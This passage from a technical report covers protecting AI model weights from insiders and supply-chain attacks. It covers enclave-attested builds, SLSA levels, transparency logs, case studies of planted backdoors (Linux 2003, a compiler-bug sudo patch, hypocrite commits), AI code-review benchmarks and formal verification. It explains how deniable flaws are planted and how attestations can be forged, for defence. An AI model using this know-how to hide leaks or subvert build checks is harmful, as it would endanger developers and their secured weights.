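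Running the same program on enclaves from several vendors would be of limited help to an AI developer. A verifier can reject a result that only one of two kinds of enclave confirms, but if both hold the weights, a flaw in either can reveal them. Distrust acknowledges that this kind of diversity protects the integrity of a program but not the secrecy of its data.

None of the attestation technologies on Distrust's list covers a GPU, so a developer could not simply run a large model on EnclaveOS. The developer could use StageX, Guix or the new NixOS bootstrap to build the parts of the loader image that have public source, such as the kernel, the Python interpreter and the program that receives the key. The image would still include NVIDIA's libraries as prebuilt binaries.

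NVIDIA's compiler tools need more care because they run during the build. If ptxas runs in the same environment as the rest of the toolchain, a tampered copy could alter programs unrelated to GPUs, including the next copy of strip. The developer can avoid this by compiling the GPU code on a separate machine and copying only the results into the image. A tampered ptxas could still corrupt the GPU code, but it could not access the tools that build everything else.

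## Building software inside an enclave: the Cambridge attestable builds prototype

Reproducible builds protect a loader only if its build gives the same output every time and somebody repeats it. An attestable build has neither requirement because it runs once inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the source it received to the binary it produced. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from the University of Cambridge and Johannes Kepler University Linz. The prototype treats the build service and the cloud company as possible attackers and trusts only the enclave hardware and a public log.

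### From a public image to a signed statement

The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and takes its jobs from GitHub Actions, a widely used build service. A build goes as follows:

1. A change to the code triggers a build, and a program on the host machine starts a fresh enclave from a published image.
2. Inside the enclave, a small program starts a sandbox, a restricted area for running untrusted code. Hugenroth and colleagues call this program the Enclave Client, but "recorder" describes its job better.
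3. The sandbox downloads the repository, including the build instructions, and reports its commit hash to the recorder. No build instruction has run yet.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the hash of the finished file.
5. The recorder asks the hardware to sign a statement containing the measurement of the enclave image, the hash of the source and the hash of the output.
6. The statement goes out with the file and into a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The host then destroys the enclave.

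Anyone who receives the file can check in moments that it has the stated hash, that the source hash belongs to the commit the auditors read, and that the image measurement is one they accept. For a loader, the key policy lists an enclave measurement instead of a file hash. Nitro's packaging tool calculates that measurement while building the image, so the build could report it too.

The log is most useful when a problem is discovered later. If a compiler in the build image turns out to be malicious, the log shows which files came from that image and can carry notices withdrawing them.

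### Why the recorder stays outside the sandbox

The hardware measures an enclave only when it starts. Build scripts run after that and can execute almost any command, so a hostile script could change whatever it can reach. If the recorder and the build shared the same space, a malicious commit could compile a leaking loader and then replace the recorded source hash with that of a clean commit. The hardware would still sign the false statement, because the enclave did start from the approved image.

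The recorder therefore accepts a source hash only once, before the build begins. It can safely take the output hash from the sandbox after the build, because a false hash would not match the file that people receive.

The sandbox that separates the build from the recorder is ordinary software, and a build that escaped from it could reach the recorder. Running one enclave inside another would separate them more strongly, but current chips can't do that. Hugenroth and colleagues tried two versions of the sandbox. One uses containerd, a standard tool for running containers, and the other adds gVisor, which intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system.

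### Clang, Linux and five stubborn Debian packages

To show that the output need not be reproducible, the researchers built five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible: iPXE, Hello, GNU Prolog, Scheme 48 and Neovim. They also built the Clang compiler, the Linux kernel and several smaller programs, including tcc and XZ Utils. None needed changes to its source code. Moving a project to the prototype typically required editing fewer than ten lines of its GitHub configuration.

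| Software | Ordinary machine, containerd | Enclave, containerd | Enclave, gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang, compilation only | 54 minutes | 63 minutes | 79 minutes |
| Linux kernel with gcc, compilation only | 4.5 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Neovim, compilation only | 185 seconds | 167 seconds | 312 seconds |
| XZ Utils, compilation only | 16 seconds | 15 seconds | 69 seconds |
| All projects, including downloads and configuration | 1 hour 22 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |

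Starting the enclave took another 42 seconds on average, which a build service could hide by keeping a few enclaves ready. Excluding startup, the enclave added about 14% to the total build time with containerd and 62% with gVisor, although the paper's introduction gives "up to 68%" for the hardened version. Some small programs compiled faster in the enclave, probably because it keeps all its files in memory.

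That overhead would matter to a company that builds software thousands of times a day. An AI developer rarely releases a new loader, so it has good reason to choose gVisor.

Attestable builds also suit the tuned GPU code that deep-learning compilers produce. This code is hard to reproduce, but a single enclave can still record the build's inputs and outputs. Tuning needs a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves cannot access directly, so the developer would have to use a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU.

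### The formal model

The evaluation measured speed and compatibility, not resistance to attack. To assess security, Hugenroth and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols. They considered altered source code, altered build output, an altered enclave image and a counterfeit repository. In each case Tamarin found an attack, but only when nobody made the relevant check.

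This result is fairly modest. For source code, for example, the proof shows roughly that the code matches the recorded hash if someone has compared them. The model assumes that the enclave and the log are trustworthy, and it doesn't cover bugs in the recorder or escapes from the sandbox. In practice, a signed statement protects only those who make the comparisons. A key service that checked the hardware's signature but ignored the image measurement would accept a statement from an attacker's own build image.

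### What the signed statement can't vouch for

If the repository contains a backdoor, the enclave builds it and accurately records where it came from. Hugenroth and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, though their log would help people find the affected files afterwards.

The source hash may also cover less than the whole program, because the prototype lets builds use the internet and a script can download something that the commit doesn't identify. The researchers propose pinning every dependency by hash or copying its source into the repository. They list sealed-off builds as an advantage of their method, but the method doesn't enforce them by cutting off the network. A loader's builders should cut it off themselves once the listed files have arrived.

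A larger gap concerns the build image, which takes up about 1.4 gigabytes and includes the compilers. Its measurement identifies the compilers but doesn't show that they are free of malicious code. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), which extends the Cambridge design, acknowledges that a malicious toolchain defeats the guarantee even if the enclave has measured it. The altered `strip` from the NixOS experiment would infect a loader inside the enclave just as it would on an ordinary server.

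Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image with reproducible builds, starting from as little ready-made code as possible, but their prototype doesn't do this. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a later builder from Confidential.ai that does. Anyone can rebuild its image from public source with StageX, the toolchain behind EnclaveOS. Developers can also keep their source code from the host by sending it to Kettle over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

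Kettle has no inner sandbox yet. Each build gets its own virtual machine, which protects the host and other builds but doesn't protect the program that writes the record from a hostile script in the same machine. An AI developer would want Kettle's image and the Cambridge recorder together, but neither system offers both.

### Repeating the build on several vendors' hardware

The protections described so far require trusting the company that makes the enclave hardware. On Nitro that company is Amazon, which also runs the cloud and signs the attestations, so the prototype gives little protection against Amazon.

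Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the same reproducible build in enclaves from different vendors, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If all three enclaves sign the same output hash, the recipient can trust it as long as at least one is uncompromised, without needing to know which. This assurance is harder to get from ordinary rebuilders, because outsiders rarely know what machines they use or whether those machines share a flaw.

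This arrangement again requires the build to be reproducible, so it would not work for Neovim as Debian packages it. The key service must also require every signature, since accepting any one of them would make the check only as secure as the weakest vendor's hardware. Only the hardware differs between the three enclaves, so if they all use the same tampered compiler, they will all produce the same tainted loader.

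Protections from different vendors can also fail to the same attack, even if the vendors are honest. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and, as Imamura recounts, extracted keys that sign attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the same technique worked against protections from both Intel and AMD. Someone with physical access to a data centre housing both kinds of builder might therefore defeat both. Placing the builders with different hosting companies would be safer.

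The attack in that 2026 paper also weakens another of the Cambridge safeguards. An attestation includes the version of the chip's firmware, so Hugenroth and colleagues expect users to reject builds from machines with known flaws. The attack used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors. AMD derives its attestation keys from that secret and the firmware version, so an attacker with the secret could probably sign an attestation that falsely listed the firmware as fully updated.

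An attacker with a stolen key could forge a build statement without access to the developer's builder. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, suggests accepting statements only from particular chips in known data centres. Hugenroth and colleagues would withdraw everything built on a broken type of chip and rebuild it. That works for most software, but if a forged statement has already got a leaking loader approved, the weights may have been stolen before the loader is withdrawn.

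A method without trusted hardware may eventually be possible. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) studies cryptographic proofs that a specific compiler turned given source into a given binary. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for anything as heavy as a full software build.

### Would it have stopped SolarWinds or xz?

Hugenroth and colleagues say that an attestable build would have revealed the SolarWinds attack through a changed measurement or a failed attestation. This is largely right. The attackers' malware, SUNSPOT, ran on a long-lived build server. A program on the host can't access an enclave's memory, and a fresh enclave wouldn't have contained SUNSPOT unless the attackers had added it to the image, which would have changed the measurement.

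Somebody would still have had to know the correct measurement. The attackers had months inside SolarWinds to look for where the company made its build images. If they had altered an image before SolarWinds approved its measurement, every later build from it would have passed. An image from an outside supplier, or one that other people had rebuilt, would have made this much harder.

The claim about xz is more cautious. The altered build file was in the release archive but not in the repository. If Jia Tan had needed to produce the archive with an attestable build, the repository would have had to contain the file or instructions that fetched it, and other people might have noticed. This would have helped only if the Linux distributions had refused archives without a valid statement. PostgreSQL's reproducible archives offer the same assurance without special hardware.

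### Where this fits in the SLSA levels

RAND asks for SLSA Level 3 as a defence against leading state-backed groups. This is the highest level in SLSA's Build track, which starts at Level 0, where nothing is required. Hugenroth and colleagues propose adding a Level 4.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes; an attacker can easily forge the record |
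| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A service that isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from their scripts | Tampering during the build by other customers or with stolen credentials |
| 4 (proposed) | An attestable or reproducible build | Tampering by whoever controls the build service |

Level 3 keeps the signing secrets out of the build script's reach for the same reason that the recorder is separate, which is that a script with access to them could write its own record. But the track's guarantees depend entirely on the build service being trustworthy. Intruders who controlled the service, as SolarWinds' attackers controlled its build server, could get a properly signed record for a tampered program. RAND's requirement therefore does not cover the attack that an AI developer has most reason to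 expect from a state.

The current version of SLSA, 1.2, still stops at Level 3. A separate draft, the *Build Environment track*, would require trusted hardware to attest the state of build machines, which in practice would be confidential virtual machines. The draft treats all software in the build image as trusted and physical attacks as an accepted risk, so it would not cover the tampered compiler or TEE.fail.

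### Microsoft's Code Transparency Service

An attestable build records what happened during the build but doesn't check whether it should have been allowed. The Code Transparency Service, which Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2023, keeps a public log of signed claims about the code that runs in enclaves and checks each claim against a policy before registering it. Users' software then refuses to connect to an enclave unless the enclave's code comes with a receipt from the log.

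For a source release, the policy can require that the code come from the project's main branch, that every commit be signed and that the repository require two-factor login. For a build, it can require approved versions of each dependency, a particular compiler setting or a scan with a particular tool. The service doesn't compile anything. The code's owner registers in advance the build container they trust, and the service accepts a build only from an enclave running that container.

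Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues tested this on projects including the encryption library OpenSSL and Triton Inference Server, which serves models and is unrelated to the Triton compiler. Each project needed only a few changed lines in its container instructions.

Such a policy would probably have blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, because their malware never appeared in the public repository. An attacker who had also stolen the policy-signing key could have registered a looser policy, but the log would have shown the change.

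Visibility is the main protection against people with real authority. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues write that registration "does not prevent dishonest or compromised issuers" but makes them accountable. Their example is a chatbot whose users worry about eavesdropping. The threat of exposure could restrain a company that wants to keep those customers, but an audit six months later is much less of a deterrent to a spy who needs to copy the model's weights only once.

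Microsoft's current service, Signing Transparency, is narrower than the 2023 design. It covers four of the company's own services, including one that stores customers' encryption keys. An entry for an enclave service can name the commit, the build number and the measurement. The policy code runs inside an enclave, so Microsoft's operators can't quietly skip it for one entry, but the documented rules mostly concern an entry's format and who may submit it. Microsoft says auditors verify that the statement is intact rather than inspect its contents. Their check shows what the company claimed about a build, but doesn't prove that the named commit produced the measurement.

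Microsoft writes the code, signs it and runs the log, so it overstated the service's independence when it announced it as "an impartial notary". An outside review, IOActive's *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft's Signing Transparency* (2025), found the implementation strong and reported one medium-risk problem, which was resolved during the review. Microsoft warns that a malicious operator could still restart the log from an earlier point and drop later entries, so users should keep their receipts and check that a restarted log still contains the matching entries.

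### When one company writes, builds and approves the loader

An AI developer that guards its own weights may fill every role. It isn't trying to deceive itself, so the relevant threat is an employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, who could still get approval for a loader that leaks the weights.

| Who turns against the company | What an attestable build changes | What that person can still do |
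|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the build servers | Tampering changes a recorded hash or makes the attestation fail | Delay or block builds |
| Developer who can commit code | The log ties the loader to the commit | Get a malicious change past the reviewers |
| Maintainer of the build image | Others can find the tampering if they rebuild the image | Add a tampered compiler if nobody does |
| Administrator of the key policy | Nothing, unless the key service checks the statement itself | Approve the hash of any loader |

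The first row is a gain because many people can usually reach a build server. The last row shows how a developer could lose that gain. If an employee reads the signed statement and types the hash into the key policy by hand, that employee can enter a different hash. The key service should accept a new measurement only with a signed statement that names an approved build image and a commit that two people have reviewed. The list of approved build images then becomes as sensitive as the key policy, and different people should control the two.

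Imamura recommends that a neutral third party house the builder, because TEE.fail makes it risky to give the machine to anyone with a reason to cheat. A cloud company is the obvious choice because its data centres are guarded, but preferably not the company that will run the loader. Otherwise a single corrupt employee might have physical access to both the builder and the enclave that holds the weights.

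A signed statement is more useful to outsiders. Without one, a regulator has to take a developer's word that two internal teams compared their hashes, whereas the regulator could check a signed statement directly. NVIDIA could also produce cuDNN as an attestable build, so that an auditor who had read the source could confirm that the published binary came from it, without NVIDIA releasing the source to anyone else.

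The AI service Tinfoil does something similar without building in an enclave. GitHub's ordinary build service calculates the measurements of Tinfoil's images and publishes them in a public log, and customers' software checks them before sending a prompt. Outsiders can also rebuild the base image because it is reproducible. This protects customers' prompts from Tinfoil. It wouldn't stop a Tinfoil employee from openly publishing a malicious version, though customers could see that the code had changed.

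Imamura's own proposal is for developers whose source must stay secret. A second enclave runs auditing tools on the source and signs their verdict together with the source hash. An outsider checks that the build and audit statements refer to the same source and build settings, and that the measurement of the built code matches that of the running enclave. The prototype covers only the audit, and ran Bandit, which looks for common security mistakes, on a Python script. A developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura wants the outsider to choose the tools and settings. The verdict would still depend on how well the tools recognise malicious code.

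## Flaws planted in source code that reviewers can read

Neither attestable builds nor matching rebuilds can stop a leak that is already in the approved source. Only a review of that source could keep the loader from getting the key. An insider who adds an obvious leak risks dismissal and prosecution, so a careful insider would plant a flaw that could pass for an honest mistake.

### One equals sign in the Linux kernel

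In 2003 Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel's source in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them refused to use it because it was proprietary, so its maker, BitMover, also provided a copy in an older system, CVS. On 4 November somebody added two lines to the CVS copy.

The lines were in a function that programs call to wait for another program to finish. They seemed to return an error if root, the account with full control of the system, called the function with an odd combination of options. Root's user number is 0. In C, `== 0` tests whether a value is zero, while `= 0` sets it to zero. The new code used `= 0` on the caller's user number, so any program that called the function with those options would have become root. C treats the result of that assignment as false, so the function would have continued without returning the error.

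According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), an expert reading the code casually would have seen harmless error checking. Confusing `=` with `==` is also a very common slip, so a trusted developer caught with this line could have called it a typo. Szepe (2003) noted on the kernel mailing list that an extra pair of brackets stopped the compiler from warning about the assignment, but this is weak evidence of intent because the line would not have compiled without them. A better clue, noted by a commenter on the blog, is that the check made no sense even with `==`, since there was no reason to forbid only root from using a harmless pair of options.

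BitMover's software, rather than a reviewer reading the code, found the change during the check it ran on the CVS files after each transfer. The next day, the company's Larry McVoy reported the problem in *BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003), listing three revisions under the username "davem". They lacked the pointer that normally linked each change to BitKeeper's records, and the developer with that username denied making them. McVoy thought somebody had broken into the server, but told the mailing list that it was "not a big deal". About two hours later, other developers pointed out what the added code did. McVoy agreed that it looked like a backdoor and admitted that he had missed the single equals sign.

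Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* records that no release contained the flaw, and nobody has identified the author. The attacker avoided review by breaking into the copy, so the change appeared only there and an automatic comparison could expose it. If the same two lines had passed normal review, both copies would have contained them and the comparison would have found no difference.

A loader's developers can rule out this trick by using simple tools to ban assignments inside conditions, or by writing the loader in Rust, which rejects them, but other slips are harder to ban.

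### The sudo patch that was correct in C

In 2015, Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr built a backdoor whose source code contained no error (*Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs*). They relied on a known bug in version 3.3 of the Clang compiler that made compiled programs get certain calculations wrong. For example, a program that added 2 to the remainder of 5 divided by 3 could get an answer other than 4.

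Bauer and colleagues targeted sudo, which looks for the user in a list of people allowed to run commands as root and skips every entry that doesn't match. They wrote a patch presented as an improvement to sudo's debugging messages, but it also made the skipping depend on the result of a sum. Sudo behaved as before when built with a correct compiler, but Clang 3.3 miscompiled the sum, so sudo stopped skipping entries and any user could become root.

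A reviewer would have seen needlessly complicated debugging code, with a comment that Bauer and colleagues describe as "the purest nonsense". They hoped that the patch would fail a code review, but thought that patiently submitting such patches to many projects would sometimes succeed. A reviewer who suspected the patch could not have shown that its source was wrong, because Bauer and colleagues had used a formal verification tool to prove it equivalent to the original. The patched program also compiled without warnings and passed sudo's own tests.

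Whoever writes such a patch can credibly blame the compiler, which somebody else wrote. An occasional contributor could submit the patch and would not have to remove the evidence afterwards, because the backdoor would disappear as people moved to newer compilers, even though the source stayed the same.

The sudo backdoor let everybody in, so anyone who built sudo with Clang 3.3 and tried it as an unlisted user would have noticed. Bauer and colleagues found it hard to restrict access to a secret command without making the patch look suspicious.

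### Why the build checks pass

Clang 3.3 could pass Wheeler's diverse double-compiling despite this bug. The bug is in the compiler's own source, so a faithful rebuild reproduces it and the binaries match. Regehr's *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors* still recommends testing the system's compiler for a trusting-trust attack, but only because it "won't hurt".

Reproducible builds don't help either if every team uses the same version of Clang. A team with another compiler would get a clean sudo, but its hash would differ from the others even without the flaw.

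Comparing the two builds' behavior is more useful than comparing their bytes. Cadar, Pina and Regehr (2015), in *Multi-Version Execution Defeats a Compiler-Bug-Based Backdoor*, ran copies of sudo built with different compilers side by side. When only one copy has the backdoor, the copies behave differently and the attack fails. This assumes that the compilers do not all share the bug. An AI developer could do the same with the small process that handles the weights key, and release a message only if both builds produce it. Both builds would need the same random numbers, or their encrypted messages would never match. The developer would also have to trust the program that compares the messages.

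Regehr also gives advice that is easier to follow. Maintainers should be suspicious of overly complicated patches and consider rewriting them, which would probably break a trigger that depends on an exact calculation. Compiler developers should fix such bugs quickly and apply the fixes to older versions still in use. In reply to a reader, he described compiling a whole Linux distribution with two compilers that differ by a single bug fix, then inspecting every program that came out differently. He expected too many harmless differences for this to work everywhere. It looks manageable for one small loader, and a team could repeat it for each serious bug that its compiler's developers fix.

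Changing the compiler can also expose a flaw in code that has already passed an audit. Cuoq (2013), in *Attack by Compiler*, points out that auditors do not recheck code each time a new compiler comes out. Most of his examples use code whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, so a new compiler may treat it differently from the old one and still follow the standard. Xu, Lu and colleagues, in *Silent Bugs Matter*, studied security bugs that even correct compilers introduce. A well-known case is code that overwrites a secret key once the program has finished with it. Because nothing reads the overwritten memory again, the compiler removes the step to save time, and the key stays in memory. Programmers blame the compiler for such bugs and compiler developers blame the programmers, which could help someone who planted one avoid blame. A loader's auditors should therefore check how the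 compiled program handles the key, and repeat the check after every compiler upgrade.

### The hypocrite commits experiment

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to measure how easily an outsider could get a deliberate flaw past the Linux kernel's reviewers. They coined the term "hypocrite commit" for a small patch that fixes a minor problem while creating a serious one.

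Wu and Lu concentrated on use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. Such a bug needs three conditions: the program frees the memory, uses it, and does so in that order. Code often meets some of these conditions already, so a patch of a few lines can supply the rest. Wu and Lu cite a kernel patch, written in good faith, that cleaned up after an error and so freed the same memory twice. The resulting vulnerability lasted five years.

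Their software found more than 5,000 places in the kernel that might be vulnerable to this, and one researcher chose three within a week. In August 2020 the researchers emailed patches to kernel maintainers under false names. They wrote that they told the maintainers about the flaw as soon as someone approved a patch, supplied a correct fix, and made sure no flawed patch was merged.

Later accounts undermine the claim that the experiment succeeded. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes the Linux news site LWN, which reported that the researchers sent five patches and only three contained real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of the three, although not always because they had noticed the bug. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the Linux Foundation's advisory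 board also concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored the invalid patches. Three patches are too few to establish a detection rate.

The study's percentages come from a different exercise, in which Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs from patches submitted between 2015 and 2020. They compared the number reviewers blocked with the number that got into the kernel.

| Type of use-after-free bug | Share that reviewers caught |
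|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.6% |
| In code that handles errors | 42.0% |
| The program has two names for the same memory | 38.4% |
| The program frees the memory indirectly | 36.3% |
| Depends on the timing of two tasks | 19.4% |

Wu and Lu treat these figures as upper limits, since some bugs that got through remain undiscovered. These bugs were honest mistakes, but someone planting a bug can choose the kind that reviewers miss most often. An attacker can also try again, and a contributor whose errors look innocent may well get three attempts. If reviewers independently caught each attempt with a probability of 56.6%, at least one of the three would succeed about 82% of the time.

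The objections were mainly ethical. In December 2020 Sarah Jamie Lewis and other researchers complained to the conference that had accepted the paper. Their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, argued that the study had experimented on developers. The university's ethics board had exempted the study, judging that it was not human research, and Wu and Lu said they had studied the process, not individuals. Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about how serious this was. Some compared it to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. Others replied that management authorises those tests and employees have accepted them, whereas the maintainers were mostly volunteers who had not been asked. One reviewer had spent time trying to mentor the fake contributor.

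In April 2021 the same group sent more poor patches. The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment and banned the whole university, but Machek (2021), also a kernel developer, pointed out that there had been no deception that year. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper, and the university apologised for the "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

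During the clean-up, kernel developers re-examined 435 commits linked to the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing and 25 had already been corrected by later commits. So about 15% of the changes had passed ordinary review with a fault, even though nobody was trying to hide anything. The rate may be lower for other contributors, since the advisory board criticised the quality of the university's patches.

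An AI developer could run a more informative version of this experiment on its own staff. Reviewers would agree in advance that some changes may contain planted flaws. A separate team would keep a list of the flaws and remove any that passed review before the loader was built.

### How well AI models review code in 2026

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions the month before. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures showing that GitHub's monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. People cannot read all this code closely, so AI review increasingly determines which changes get a person's attention.

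The same models find flaws that people have missed. Chen and colleagues built a reviewer called PRGuard and gave it about 80 past changes from widely used projects, and it blocked 19. The researchers read the source and confirmed that 14 of these were real flaws. They wrote working attacks for 12, none previously disclosed. One flaw let an attacker take over other customers' orders in an online shop.

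For their main test, Chen and colleagues assembled changes with a known flaw, mostly by reconstructing old vulnerabilities or undoing part of a real security fix. They also included corrected versions to measure false alarms. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) instead planted 208 new attacks in real projects, nearly all of them web software written in Python. *Not In My Git Yard* tests LILY, a non-AI tool that runs the old and new versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. LILY raises an alarm if the new version requests a combination of operating system services that is both new and unusual for that program.

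| Reviewer | What it examined | Flaws or backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | 63 flawed changes | 68% | 5 of 50 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro | The same 63 | 78% | 4 of 50 |
| CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer | 31 flawed changes | 77% | 0 of 6 |
| Six AI reviewers tested by Wang and colleagues | 208 planted attacks, each in a single change | 42–79% | Not measured |
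| LILY | 13 backdoored commits | 90% | 0.2% |
| LILY | 50 backdoored releases | 83% | 4.3% |

The results in the rows come from tests on different sets of code, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The AI results are likely to understate what the best AI reviewers could do by December 2026, because Wang and colleagues used smaller or older models and stronger ones have appeared since both studies.

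CodeRabbit blocked 24 of its 31 changes but identified the real flaw in only 16. In one case it flagged the display of a secret, but the actual fault was a missing check on who owned a record. A developer who fixed only the reported problem would have left the dangerous one in place. CodeRabbit did worse on changes that lacked a necessary safeguard, blocking 9 of 14 but identifying the flaw in only 3. When the evidence was in files outside the change, it failed to identify the flaw in all seven attempts.

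PRGuard's results also varied between runs. When Chen and colleagues repeated 44 of the reviews, up to a quarter of the verdicts changed. A loader's developers could run several reviews of each change and investigate if any review flags a problem. This would produce more false alarms, but the number would be manageable for a loader that rarely changes. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a hundred changes a year would produce about ten false alarms. The same rate across a dependency with 10,000 changes a year would produce about a thousand, and reviewers would soon stop taking them seriously.

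LILY's low rate of false alarms makes it more practical for large dependencies, but it may work less well on a loader. The backdoors in its test made programs do something conspicuous, such as opening a command line for the attacker. A loader routinely handles secrets and sends data out, so a leak might not require any unusual service from the operating system. None of these tests covered leaks from enclave programs or flaws like the one in sudo, where the source is correct. There is even less evidence for compiled code, and it includes the single test mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5 recognised the xz backdoor as malicious.

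Attackers can privately run a planted flaw through the same commercial review tools and revise it until none of them flags it, so the published rates may be too optimistic against a determined attacker. AI also makes it easier to search a compiler's bug list for something useful, and an insider can now claim that a model wrote the faulty line.

Reviewers have an advantage because the code stays available. An AI developer can check the whole loader again whenever a better model appears, although by then the weights may already have been stolen. The developer can also keep its review system private. It should use models from more than one company, since a model that wrote a flaw may fail to notice it. Models can also rewrite a convoluted patch more simply with little effort, which Regehr advised maintainers to do by hand.

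### Proving where the secrets can go

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws without anyone having to spot them. Developers write a precise specification of what the program may do, then prove that the code meets this specification for every possible input. A proof checker, which can be a small program, verifies each step.

The property closest to what a loader needs is called noninterference. Let w be the weights, x the users' requests and O(w, x) everything that the program sends out. Noninterference requires that the weights make no difference to the output:

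O(w, x) = O(w′, x) for all w, w′ and x.

A working loader can't satisfy this, because a model's answers depend on its weights. The specification therefore has to make an exception for the permitted answers, f(w, x), and nothing else:

if f(w, x) = f(w′, x), then O(w, x) = O(w′, x).

A loader that added even one byte of the weights to an answer would break this rule, since two sets of weights that gave the same answers could then produce different output. The key needs a similar rule. The process that holds it may pass on the decrypted weights but nothing else that depends on the key.

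This kind of proof doesn't depend on how innocent the code looks. If the Linux developers had tried to prove that the 2003 function never changed the caller's user number, the proof would have failed at the new line. The sudo patch shows why a proof about the source isn't enough. Bauer and colleagues suggest two ways to extend such a proof to the binary. One is to use the certified compiler CompCert. In 2011, Regehr and colleagues reported wrong translations in every other C compiler they tested, but none in the parts of CompCert that its proof covered. The other is translation validation. Bauer and colleagues called this "still a research-level problem", although another team had already done it for a small operating system kernel, seL4.

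Several research systems have come close to what a loader needs:

| System | What its developers proved | What the proof doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C (2009) | The C code meets its specification; by 2013, also that it can keep programs' data apart, and that most of the binary matches the C | Leaks through timing; start-up code; the programs that run on it |
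| Ironclad Apps, from Microsoft (2014) | Every instruction of four small server programs, and the software beneath them, meets its specification | Flaws in the hardware; leaks through timing |
| /CONFIDENTIAL, for Intel SGX enclaves (2016) | An enclave program's machine code can send data out only through a small library that encrypts it | Whether the program should have sent that data |
| Komodo, for Arm processors (2017) | The software that manages enclaves protects them from the operating system and from one another | Whether the program inside an enclave is honest |

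Ironclad Apps is the nearest precedent for a verified loader. It proved properties of the assembly code, which removed the need to trust a compiler, and combined the proofs with attestation. One of its four programs answered questions about a private database while limiting what the answers revealed. /CONFIDENTIAL also examines machine code and would catch a leak that a compiler introduced. But its library encrypts whatever the program gives it, so a malicious loader could still send the weights to an accomplice posing as a customer.

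### What the proofs take for granted

These proofs all assume that the processor behaves as its documentation describes, an assumption that attacks on enclave hardware such as TEE.fail break. Most of the proofs also don't cover timing, so a program could satisfy its specification and still reveal a secret through how long it takes to respond. HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Firefox uses, addresses part of this problem with a proof that secrets don't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the code accesses. A loader could use such a library to decrypt the weights.

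The specification is a more likely target for an insider. If it permits a diagnostic message with any contents, a loader that leaks the key in that message will satisfy the specification. Reviewers therefore have to read the specification as closely as they would otherwise read the code. It should be much shorter than the code, and a mistake in it is easier to see than one spread across several files. Reviewers must also check that the proof contains no unproved assumptions added for convenience. CompCert's guarantee holds only if the source does not rely on behaviour the C standard leaves undefined.

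The proof must then apply to the binary that the hardware measures. An AI developer could make the key service reject any measurement that lacks a valid proof, and have two teams run the proof checker on separate machines. Each change to the loader would need an updated proof, which is a good reason to change the loader rarely.

The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labor it takes. The proof for seL4's 8,700 lines took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. AI models can now write long machine-checked proofs, which should reduce the labor considerably. The developer wouldn't have to trust the model, because the proof checker would reject a faulty proof.

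### Why a whole inference stack is much harder

The software that runs a large model is far bigger than anything in the table. The Linux kernel had more than 28 million lines when Wu and Lu studied it, over 3,000 times as many as seL4. PyTorch, the serving engine and the GPU driver add millions more, and their developers change the code every week. Regehr thought in 2015 that just compiling an operating system kernel with CompCert would be a project in itself.

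GPU serving code is hard to formally verify for reasons besides its size. Outsiders don't have the source of NVIDIA's libraries or a complete description of how its chips execute machine code, so they have nothing precise to prove theorems about. Thousands of GPU threads run at once, and a proof has to hold for every order in which they might access memory. The serving engine also processes data from many users together to keep the chips busy, which makes it harder to state exactly what each answer may depend on.

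A developer can avoid most of this by verifying only the small programs through which secrets must pass. One would be the separate process that handles the key and passes the decrypted weights to the serving engine. Another would be a checkpoint that controls the enclave's only route to the outside. The developer would have to prove that nothing can bypass the checkpoint, which requires a verified kernel or similar software to keep the processes apart, and hardware protection that stops the GPU from writing outside its assigned memory. The serving engine could then remain unverified, but it would still hold the weights and could try to hide them in its answers. The proof would guarantee that every answer went through the checkpoint, but protection against the engine would depend on how much data the checkpoint let out.

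## Limiting what a subverted enclave can send out

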